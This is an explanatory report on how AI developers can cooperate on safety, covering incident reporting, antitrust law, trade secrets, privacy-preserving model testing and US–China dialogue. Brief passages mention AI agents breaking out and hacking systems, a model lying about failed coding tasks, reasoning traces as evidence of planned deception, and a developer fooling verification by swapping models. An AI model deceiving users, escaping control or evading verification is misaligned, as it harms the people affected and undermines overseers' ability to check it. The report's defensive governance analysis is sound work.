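These deadlines would have changed little in July. OpenAI identified its agents on a Monday and went public on Tuesday, though it would have had until Friday to report. Counting from the same Monday, a preliminary report would have been due on 19 August, one week before the full reports appeared. In this case, a fast exchange of technical traces would have been more useful than a deadline.

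Deadlines could matter much more for other incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November that OpenAI and other developers had since disclosed further cases of agents breaking out, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. A voluntary exchange cannot speed up reports from companies that stay out of it. President Trump's AI task force discussed national reporting standards that could also cover those companies. It also considered how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Existing legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats comes from a 2015 US law, which was due to expire in December 2026.

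## What competition law allows

Companies that warn each other about threats or do research together must also obey competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law. Regulators distrust agreements between rivals because customers depend on competition for lower prices and better products. If the only two bakers in a town agree to close on Mondays, neither loses sales to the other, and their customers can't buy bread that day. An agreement between AI developers could harm customers in the same way, even if the developers call it a safety measure.

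### Agreements that courts ban and agreements they weigh

The main US rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban a huge number of ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

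Some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, if they have no purpose beyond restricting competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits, but they may still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

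Those benefits normally have to be benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a reason for suppressing competition. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this case may prevent courts from weighing AI safety against lost competition.

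Developers can argue that research that makes models more reliable improves competition, because customers want safe products. This argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who don't buy AI, though the economic case for joint safety research is strongest there. But a project that leaves every partner free to sell what it likes does little harm to competition, so it needs little justification, far less than an agreement to slow down would.

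### The US law on joint research

Congress passed a law in 1984 to reassure companies that wanted to do research together, and in 1993 extended it to joint production. The law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason.

The Act defines a joint venture broadly. It includes experiments, the study of scientific questions, the development and testing of basic engineering techniques, the building of prototypes, and the exchange of research information. The partners don't need to set up a new company, since a contract is enough. But the Act excludes several kinds of conduct, among them:

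- exchanging information about costs, prices, sales or marketing that the project does not reasonably require;
- restricting how a partner markets its own products, with some exceptions for what the venture itself produces;
- restricting a partner's other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information or the venture's results;
- dividing up a market.

Partners can also limit the damages they might have to pay if, within 90 days of signing their agreement, they tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who is taking part and what the project is for. The government then publishes a notice. A company that wins an ordinary antitrust case receives three times its loss, but against a notified venture it receives only the loss itself, plus interest and legal costs. If a start-up proved that a joint project had cost it $100 million, notification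 would reduce the award from $300 million to about $100 million.

Notification does not make a project legal. The government can still ask a court to stop it, and the limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notice.

### The missing guidelines

Companies used to have more detailed advice from guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. Askell and colleagues relied on these guidelines in 2019. They included "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a project. One zone covered research if at least three independent competitors had the means and incentive to do similar work.

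That rule creates a difficulty for joint safety projects. A method of checking claims is more useful if every leading developer adopts it, but each developer that joins the research leaves one fewer independent competitor. Shared ownership also makes it harder to count independent competitors. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's critical commentary *The "Safety" Cartel*.

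The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. AI Central reports that they asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and closed the comment period in May. They had issued nothing by July. In November, most of the experts consulted by the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption for AI safety, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

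The withdrawal did not change the law. Companies lost a published statement of when the agencies would leave them alone, so they now rely more on court decisions and their own lawyers.

### The European exemption

The European Union's main treaty rule, Article 101, bans agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits meet certain conditions. Since July 2023, a regulation has exempted whole categories of research agreements, so partners don't have to argue each case. Partners that already compete qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 per cent, so two companies with 15 and 12 per cent would not.

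Companies above the limit may still work together, but they have to assess for themselves whether their agreement meets the treaty's conditions. Whether they exceed the limit depends largely on how a regulator defines the market, which normally consists of the products that the research could improve or replace. For a device that checks how many chips a company has used, this might be a small market for monitoring equipment. For a better method of training models, it would probably be the market for AI models, and the leading developers could together exceed 25 per cent of it.

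The regulation exempts an agreement only if all partners have full access to the final results, although universities and research institutes can agree to use them only for further research. The whole agreement loses the exemption if it aims to limit the partners' output or sales, with narrow exceptions, or to stop them from doing independent research in unrelated fields.

In *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined how these problems affect proposals for cooperation between developers. They saw tensions with competition law but argued that careful design could ease them. The three cases below show how much these tensions depend on the design.

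### Building a shared verification tool

Suppose five developers jointly pay for a tool that measures how much computing power a training run used. They publish the design, and each can still build a rival tool and train whatever models it likes. This project fits the American legal definition of a joint venture, and the partners can notify the antitrust authorities of it. The legal risk is low because the project limits nobody's output.

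The risk rises if the partners add restrictions that the research doesn't need. They might refuse to license the tool to a smaller competitor and then persuade customers to buy only from companies that have it. They might also agree that none of them will develop anything better.

The carmakers Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings on systems that clean diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. They also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing to hold the technology back. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers developing other parts of the technology together, such as a common design for the filler neck and dosing software.

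Building a tool for checking limits is separate from agreeing to adopt a limit, so developers can build the tool while it is still unclear whether the limit is legal.

### Exchanging test results before release

If two developers share the results of safety tests on unreleased models, one might learn in March that its rival will launch a model in May and that the model is weak at programming. That developer might then postpone its own launch or charge more, which would hurt customers even if the companies had not agreed on anything.

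US courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, so it matters what companies share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a policy statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2014. The agencies thought companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack or ways to defend against it. This assurance did not cover information about prices, output or business plans. A warning about a new jailbreak resembles the technical information, but a full report on an unreleased model can reveal both its abilities and its launch date.

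The EU can be stricter when competitors discuss future plans. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), its Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to infringe competition law.

Partners can lower the legal risk by sharing only what a rival needs to protect the public. They could remove launch dates and commercial test scores, or send the results to a neutral tester that reports only dangerous weaknesses. They could also keep the results away from staff who plan products and prices. In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of this risk by testing models already on sale. But if partners wait until release to test a model, a warning may come too late to prevent harm.

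### Agreeing to delay a model

The riskiest case is an agreement between three developers that none will release a model able to break into computer networks until its safeguards pass an agreed test. Each would be withholding a product it might otherwise have sold. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output. If the court found that the agreement had no purpose except to limit output, it would be illegal per se, and evidence of the model's danger would probably not change that.

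The companies could defend the delay more easily if it were a small part of a real joint project. For example, partners that had found a serious flaw in all their models might hold back the affected feature for two weeks while they fixed it together. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if the delay were reasonably necessary for the repair. A promise to hold back every stronger model for six months would be much harder to defend in this way.

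The research laws would do little to protect an agreement to slow down together. The American Act excludes agreements that restrict how partners market their own products, and the European exemption excludes most limits on output. Holland & Knight contrasts such an agreement with a legally much safer one, in which companies promise to invest jointly in safety research but each sets its own timetable.

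Any company may still delay its own model, though it could lose customers to its rivals. A government could prevent this by ordering all of them to wait, since obeying a legal order is not an agreement between companies. Rivals may also lobby together for such an order, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover joint appeals to government.

### The exemption dispute of 2026

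On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to slow down. Holland & Knight report that he described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and suggested that the government mediate between the companies or waive some antitrust rules. Three days later, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver for their safety talks.

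Amodei and Lehane were probably talking about different things. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow development. Lehane could be right that the law allows cooperation on safety, and Amodei could be right that an agreement to slow development needs the government's help.

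The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for an exemption and accused the companies of "moat digging", or seeking protection from challengers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to discussion. He said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said he would meet any leading developer that had a concern, but that none had asked.

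Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption. Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, as saying that existing laws already apply to dangerous AI products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That goes well beyond what joint research needs. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published the same day, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse".

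Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced a narrower bill in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to a summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), the bill would let companies share information and help each other with specified risks, such as model theft or the use of models as weapons. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that the exemption applied to them. Price-fixing, boycotts and the division of markets would stay illegal.

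PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, also says that the bill would cover "limited delays or restrictions" in response to those risks. If so, companies could agree on some short delays, but the bill would not authorise a general slowdown.

The bill's prospects were uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. At the start of December, lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in the final defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats had also won both houses in the November elections, so a different Congress would take over in January.

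In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation that would bind every developer, suggesting that Congress consider independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, notes that no new law had followed in the eleven weeks since his first essay. A legal duty to pause would make the exemption for a voluntary slowdown largely unnecessary, but it would not settle how freely companies may share research.

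### Does cooperation shut out smaller rivals?

Some smaller developers suspect that the leaders want safety rules to stay ahead. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could let leading companies set the rules and standards for everyone else, according to Infocom. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made a related point about fixed costs. A $5 million audit takes 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million.

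Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the term to Anthropic, which has volunteered to admit outside evaluators and wants governments to require the same of its competitors. The leading companies have a commercial reason to want protection. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed for that article, thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine but warns of a conflict of interest.

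A rule can exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover developers of very large models only if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The exemption answers much of Sacks's objection to that proposal, although small models can be dangerous too. It answers less of Gomez's objection, because the largest companies could still shape standards that customers later expect every company to meet.

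The objection applies to joint research only if the partners keep important results to themselves. A published test lowers a small developer's costs because it no longer has to write its own, while research shared only among the partners could raise them. AI Central cites Project Glasswing as an example. Anthropic had a security reason for restricting access to its model, but a software company outside the project could not use the model to find flaws in its own products.

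Partners can deal with part of this problem by letting any qualified developer join on the same terms and by publishing whatever is safe to publish. The planned standards body for AI would need similar rules. Some results, such as working jailbreaks, must stay private, and a neutral organisation is better placed than the outsiders' competitors to decide which outsiders to trust with them.

### How much research the law stops

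Competition law seems to block very little joint safety research. AI developers have tested each other's models, traced circuits in language models and exchanged threat information without a special exemption. Current and former officials from both parties say the law permits such work. But these projects were fairly modest, and public examples don't show how many other projects lawyers stopped early.

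Just Security argues that uncertainty itself deters useful collaboration, because researchers need to respond to new risks quickly. There is some evidence for this in the year or so that the Frontier Model Forum's members took to settle the scope of their information-sharing agreement, although they also had confidentiality and other questions to consider. Some supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill suspect that legal risk is partly a pretext. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an AI safety campaign group, said in a press release from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

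A cautious lawyer can block a project even when a lawsuit is unlikely. Suppose a joint project is worth $5 million to a company, and its lawyers see a 3 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit with $100 million in proven damage. With triple damages, the expected cost is 0.03 × $300 million, or $9 million. The company counts only its own $5 million gain, not the benefit to the public, so it stays out. If the partners notify the project, the expected cost falls to about $3 million and the company can join.

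Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a planned project. The department then states in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the project. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. Neither would prevent a private company from suing, though Mondaq notes that courts may find the agencies' guidance persuasive. An exemption passed by Congress would give stronger protection.

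The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies that kind of protection, but only until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the defence bill would extend the Act to 2035, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own. If the Act lapsed, the 2014 policy statement would still show how the agencies view such sharing but would not protect companies from private lawsuits.

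Prompt review letters and new guidelines would probably remove most of the remaining doubt about joint research. The developers could start by submitting one specific project, such as the shared verification tool, and publishing the agency's answer. Guidance would not be enough for an agreed delay, because the agencies cannot make an illegal agreement legal.

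## Trade secrets, security and national borders

A joint project can be legal and still fail because one partner would have to reveal something it wants to keep secret. Partners can sometimes share a result without the secret behind it, though every way of doing so has drawbacks. Rivals in different countries also have to deal with export controls and each other's governments.

### Results that belong to a product

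Much safety research on a language model depends on how its developer trained it. Suppose a team finds that changing the reward in one stage of training stops its model from lying about failed programming tasks. To repeat the experiment, a rival would need the reward, the mix of training data and the software for that stage, all of which are part of how the developer builds its product. If the team shared only the general idea, the rival might fail to reproduce the result and not know why.

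The same conflict affects models' written reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals could train their own models on that text, but the text is also some of the best evidence of whether a model plans to deceive. Anthropic did not have access to it when testing OpenAI's models in 2025.

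A company that keeps an innovation secret can sell a better product for longer, while its customers get used to the product and find it hard to switch. Askell and colleagues add that being first is not always an advantage, because companies that enter the market later can benefit from the leader's research for free. This gives the leader another reason not to publish.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A paper on how to control a model could easily count as strategic, even though the embargo did not single out safety papers. Developers release new models every few months, so a six-month-old result may describe a model that few people still use. Partners can reduce this problem by agreeing on a review deadline before they start. For example, each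 might have 60 days to ask for the removal of specific trade secrets, after which the others may publish the rest.

### Weights, ownership and staff

Anyone who copies a model's weights can keep using the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 13 minutes.

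Outsiders have leaked weights before. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. A hostile state might steal weights directly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies may be unable to stop such theft without government help. Each copy at a partner's site gives thieves another target, so giving researchers access where the weights are already stored is safer than sending them copies.

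Partners also need to agree in advance on who will own the results. Under US patent law, each co-owner of an invention may use it and license it to others without asking or paying the rest, unless they have agreed otherwise. One partner could therefore license a joint method to another partner's competitor. Older contracts may also give outsiders access to the results. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest. A rival that developed a secret method with OpenAI would want to know whether Microsoft would receive it too. Publishing everything avoids most of these disputes, but it is not an option for results that would help attackers.

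The people who could do the joint work are often the ones each company can least spare. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. With such competition for staff, a company will hesitate to send its best safety researcher to work beside a rival for six months. It may also fear that the researcher will join the rival and reveal its secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI engineers to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. A company can work around the shortage by relying on people outside its main product teams, as Anthropic did when researchers in its fellowship programme wrote the software for tracing circuits.

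### Ways to share without disclosing

Partners have four main ways to test a model, or use a test, that its owner will not hand over.

| Method | What the other side learns | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface | The model's answers | The tester cannot look inside the model, and its owner sees the questions |
| Neutral third party | Only the results that both sides agreed to release | The third party holds both sides' secrets |
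| Secure hardware | The output of a program that both sides approved | Both sides must trust the chip and its maker |
| Cryptographic proof | The result, and the fact that one fixed model produced it | A very large amount of extra computation |

A controlled interface is the easiest way to give another developer access to a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic used one in 2025. But an interface can reveal parts of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using the same interface as ordinary customers. The attack relied on information about the probability of each word. An owner can make it harder by withholding that information, but some safety tests need it.

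The interface also doesn't hide a secret test, such as a government institute's questions about pathogens, from the model's owner. A neutral third party can take the questions from one side and the model from the other, run the test and report only the score. But the third party then becomes a very attractive target for thieves and needs staff whom both sides trust.

Secure hardware can replace some of that trust. The process is roughly this:

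1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on its exact code.
2. The chip loads the program into a protected area of memory that even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read.
3. The chip signs a statement of which program it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. Each side checks the statement and then sends its secret in encrypted form, one the weights and the other the questions.
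5. The program releases the score and deletes the rest.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using the small open model GPT-2 as a stand-in for a private one. The chip is the weak point. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from computers with secure Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a developer has when it runs the test in its own data centre, so a neutral site would be safer.

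### Proving a result about a hidden model

The fourth method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a test of a private model it works like this:

1. **Commit to the model.** The developer calculates a short fingerprint of all the weights, mixed with a random number, and publishes it. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights, and the developer cannot switch to another model without the fingerprint ceasing to match.
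2. **Run the test.** The tester sends the questions. The developer runs the model privately and returns the answers.
3. **Prove the result.** The developer's software writes the whole computation as a set of equations. It produces a short proof that weights matching the fingerprint, put through those equations, give those answers.
4. **Check the proof.** The tester runs a small program that accepts or rejects the proof without seeing the weights.

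It may seem impossible to check billions of calculations with a short proof. The trick is to check them at random points. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that

*A* = [1 2; 3 4] times *B* = [5 6; 7 8] equals *C* = [19 22; 43 50],

where a semicolon starts a new row. After seeing the claim, the checker picks two random numbers, say *r* = (2, 3), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Here *Br* = (28, 38), so *A*(*Br*) = (104, 236), and *Cr* is also (104, 236). If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would have been (104, 239) and the check would have failed. A false claim can pass only if the random numbers happen to hide the error, which is extremely unlikely when the checker draws them from a very large range.

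Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. In the simple version, the checker sees the matrices. Zero-knowledge systems apply related checks to numbers the checker can't see, using the fingerprint in their place.

The largest model in a well-documented proof of this kind has 13 billion parameters. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one complete pass through such a model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If proving time grew in proportion to parameter count, a model 100 times as large would need about a day for each pass.

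Random sampling reduces the time needed for proofs. Suppose a test has 12,000 questions, and proving each answer takes one machine 15 minutes. Proving them all would take 125 days. The tester could instead collect all the answers and then demand proofs for 300 chosen at random, which would take about three days. If the developer had faked 1 per cent of the answers, the tester would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

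Even with a valid proof, the developer could cheat by committing to a cautious model and selling a different one, so the tester should also demand proofs for a few answers that ordinary customers received. The tester usually has to know the model's general layout, such as the number of layers, which some developers keep secret. A proof that a model scored 98 per cent also means little if the questions were poor.

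### Working across borders

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, Chinese researchers overtook British ones in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Cooperation between companies has a longer and more awkward history. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced "residual" networks, which made it practical to train much deeper networks and benefited developers everywhere. Joint ventures also helped China's semiconductor industry grow, which some American politicians would see as a warning.

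Export controls mainly restrict hardware. On 16 November 2026, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres (CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*). Chinese companies had been renting such chips in Southeast Asia to train their models, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The same rules could affect an American and a Chinese team that wanted to share a large cluster for safety experiments.

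Export controls can also cover knowledge. Academics who work with partners in a rival country may have to check them against sanctions lists, look into their military links and consult the US Commerce Department's list of controlled items, which includes some encryption software. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both are in California. American export rules generally don't cover published information, so researchers who plan to publish everything avoid much of this difficulty.

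Distance matters more between the US and China than it would between friendly countries. On 30 November the US government warned companies of growing risks in China, including possible restrictions on staff entering or leaving the country. China called the warning a smear. Hours earlier it had imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Partners who cannot easily travel must meet online, and in winter a nine-to-five day in Beijing runs from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. in Washington.

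The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which can cause misunderstandings even when the translation is correct. A Chinese institute that agrees to joint work on AI *anquan* might expect to study attacks by hackers, while its American partner expects to study models that deceive their users.

### When a partner plants a weakness

The fear that a partner will hide a flaw in a jointly built checking tool is realistic, because someone has already done something similar to XZ Utils, a free compression program found in many Linux systems. A programmer using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to the program and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in it that could have given an attacker control of many computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were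 taking about half a second longer than usual.

The XZ case supports Bucknall and colleagues' proposal of open development with rewards for finding flaws. Freund could trace the fault because the program was open, but nobody was paying people to look for it, and he found it largely by luck. Suppose each expert who examines a tool has an independent 5 per cent chance of spotting a hidden flaw. Five experts would have a 23 per cent chance of finding it and 50 would have a 92 per cent chance, so it is worth paying many experts to look.

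Part of the XZ backdoor was in the packaged version that users downloaded but not in the public source code. Each partner should therefore compile its own copy of the tool from the source code and confirm that all the copies are identical. Hardware is harder to check because a factory may depart from a published design. Each partner could pick finished devices at random and take them apart.

Countries do not always need to share the finished tool. They have agreed on common cryptographic standards through the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own implementations. To check AI systems, two countries could likewise each build a device to a common design and use both devices to measure the same thing.

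### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same in 1988. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By then it had still not come into force, largely because the United States doubted that compliance could be verified. The Soviet Union preferred to measure explosions with distant seismometers, while the United States wanted to put instruments close to the bomb.

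In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure the power of one nuclear explosion at its own test site. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. To measure an explosion at close range, they ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the scientists calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. Both countries also recorded the explosions with distant seismometers, so they could compare the two methods.

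The visitors learned the power of the bomb but not its design. Cables near a bomb can also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about how it works, so the rules the two countries agreed on in 1990 let the host use equipment to block them. The treaty came into force that December.

Developers or governments could try the same with computing power. Each side would train a model of an agreed size and let the other measure the run with its own instruments. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for devices that don't require knowledge of the AI chip's design, much as the cable didn't require knowledge of the bomb's. The comparison has limits, because an explosion happens at one place and time and shakes the ground, while a developer can spread a training run over several months and sites. The Cold War negotiators also had an agreed limit, which the experiment helped them to enforce,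 and no such limit exists for AI.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments announced the dialogue in similar words, but the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government called it an "AI" dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

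The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company and the US government needed to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But the two governments have not published a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

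Chinese expectations were similar but went a little further. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from October, listed three topics for the next session: how to classify risks, what to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. It also called for consequences for a side that failed to report.

On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the part of their dialogue closest to joint research, although it is still coordination unless they also test something together.

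Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected "globalist" regulation (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The same day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That extends a narrower agreement from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden said humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

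The officials scheduled the next session for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The commitments announced up to then cover talks, warnings and principles, and none sets up a joint experiment. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the September results. The new controls on chips and robots suggest he may be right. If the exchange on testing goes ahead, the two sides could start by comparing how they test models for false answers in English and Chinese. Neither would have to hand over weights or reveal anything about weapons.

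## How research consortia, funds and standards bodies have worked

Two companies can exchange test results once under a simple contract, but joint research that lasts for years needs an organisation. Its founders have to settle who pays, who decides what to study, who may use the results and what happens to a member that benefits more than it contributes. Chipmakers, nuclear operators and chemical companies faced these questions decades before AI developers did, and researchers have measured some of the effects of the arrangements these industries chose.

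### SEMATECH

In 1987, fourteen competing American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH, a research consortium through which they funded and carried out research and shared the results. The members made about four fifths of America's chips and were losing sales to Japanese rivals. SEMATECH spent roughly $200 million a year, half of it from the US Defense Department.

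The members paid the other half. Each owed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large firms, since a firm with sales of $20 million paid 5 per cent and one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 per cent. Members also lent engineers, who made up more than half of the technical staff.

SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop production methods together. IBM and AT&T each contributed a memory chip design to practise on at the consortium's factory in Austin, Texas. But production methods are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets, and members did not want to share their best ones with competitors' engineers. Around 1990, SEMATECH shifted to paying the suppliers of chipmaking equipment to improve their machines. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research*, describe this as a move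 from horizontal collaboration, between rivals, to vertical collaboration, between customers and suppliers.

Some members disliked the change. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993. Firms that left complained that SEMATECH had strayed from its purpose and that their own research gave better returns. Suppliers could also sell the improved machines to chipmakers that had contributed nothing.

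SEMATECH's members found it easier to pay others to improve the machines they all bought than to teach each other their best production methods. AI developers could expect much the same. Their training methods resemble the chipmakers' production methods, while software for running tests, secure chips and tools for checking proofs are more like the machines, in that every firm needs them but none sells them as its main product.

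Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, estimated how SEMATECH, the chipmakers' consortium, affected its members' research spending. Spending should have risen if SEMATECH mainly committed members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, and fallen if it mainly saved them from repeating each other's work. The study compared how research spending as a share of sales changed after 1987 among members and among other American chipmakers. For example, if the share had risen from 12 to 13 per cent among members and from 12 to 15 per cent among the others, the estimated effect would have been minus 2 percentage points. Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year.

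Lower spending could mean less duplication or less research, and in the spillover model firms sometimes set up joint projects to do less research. SEMATECH was badly suited to that purpose because it did not limit members' own research. The members also gave up government funding after 1996 and continued the work, so they presumably thought it was worth paying for. However, the firms that joined differed from those that did not, and the estimate may partly reflect those differences.

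Budgets can be a misleading measure of a joint project's success. If five AI developers each put $20 million into a joint safety project and then each cut $25 million from their own safety teams, total spending falls by $25 million. That could be a saving if the teams had been writing the same tests, but it would be a loss if they had been looking for different dangers.

### The Japanese consortia

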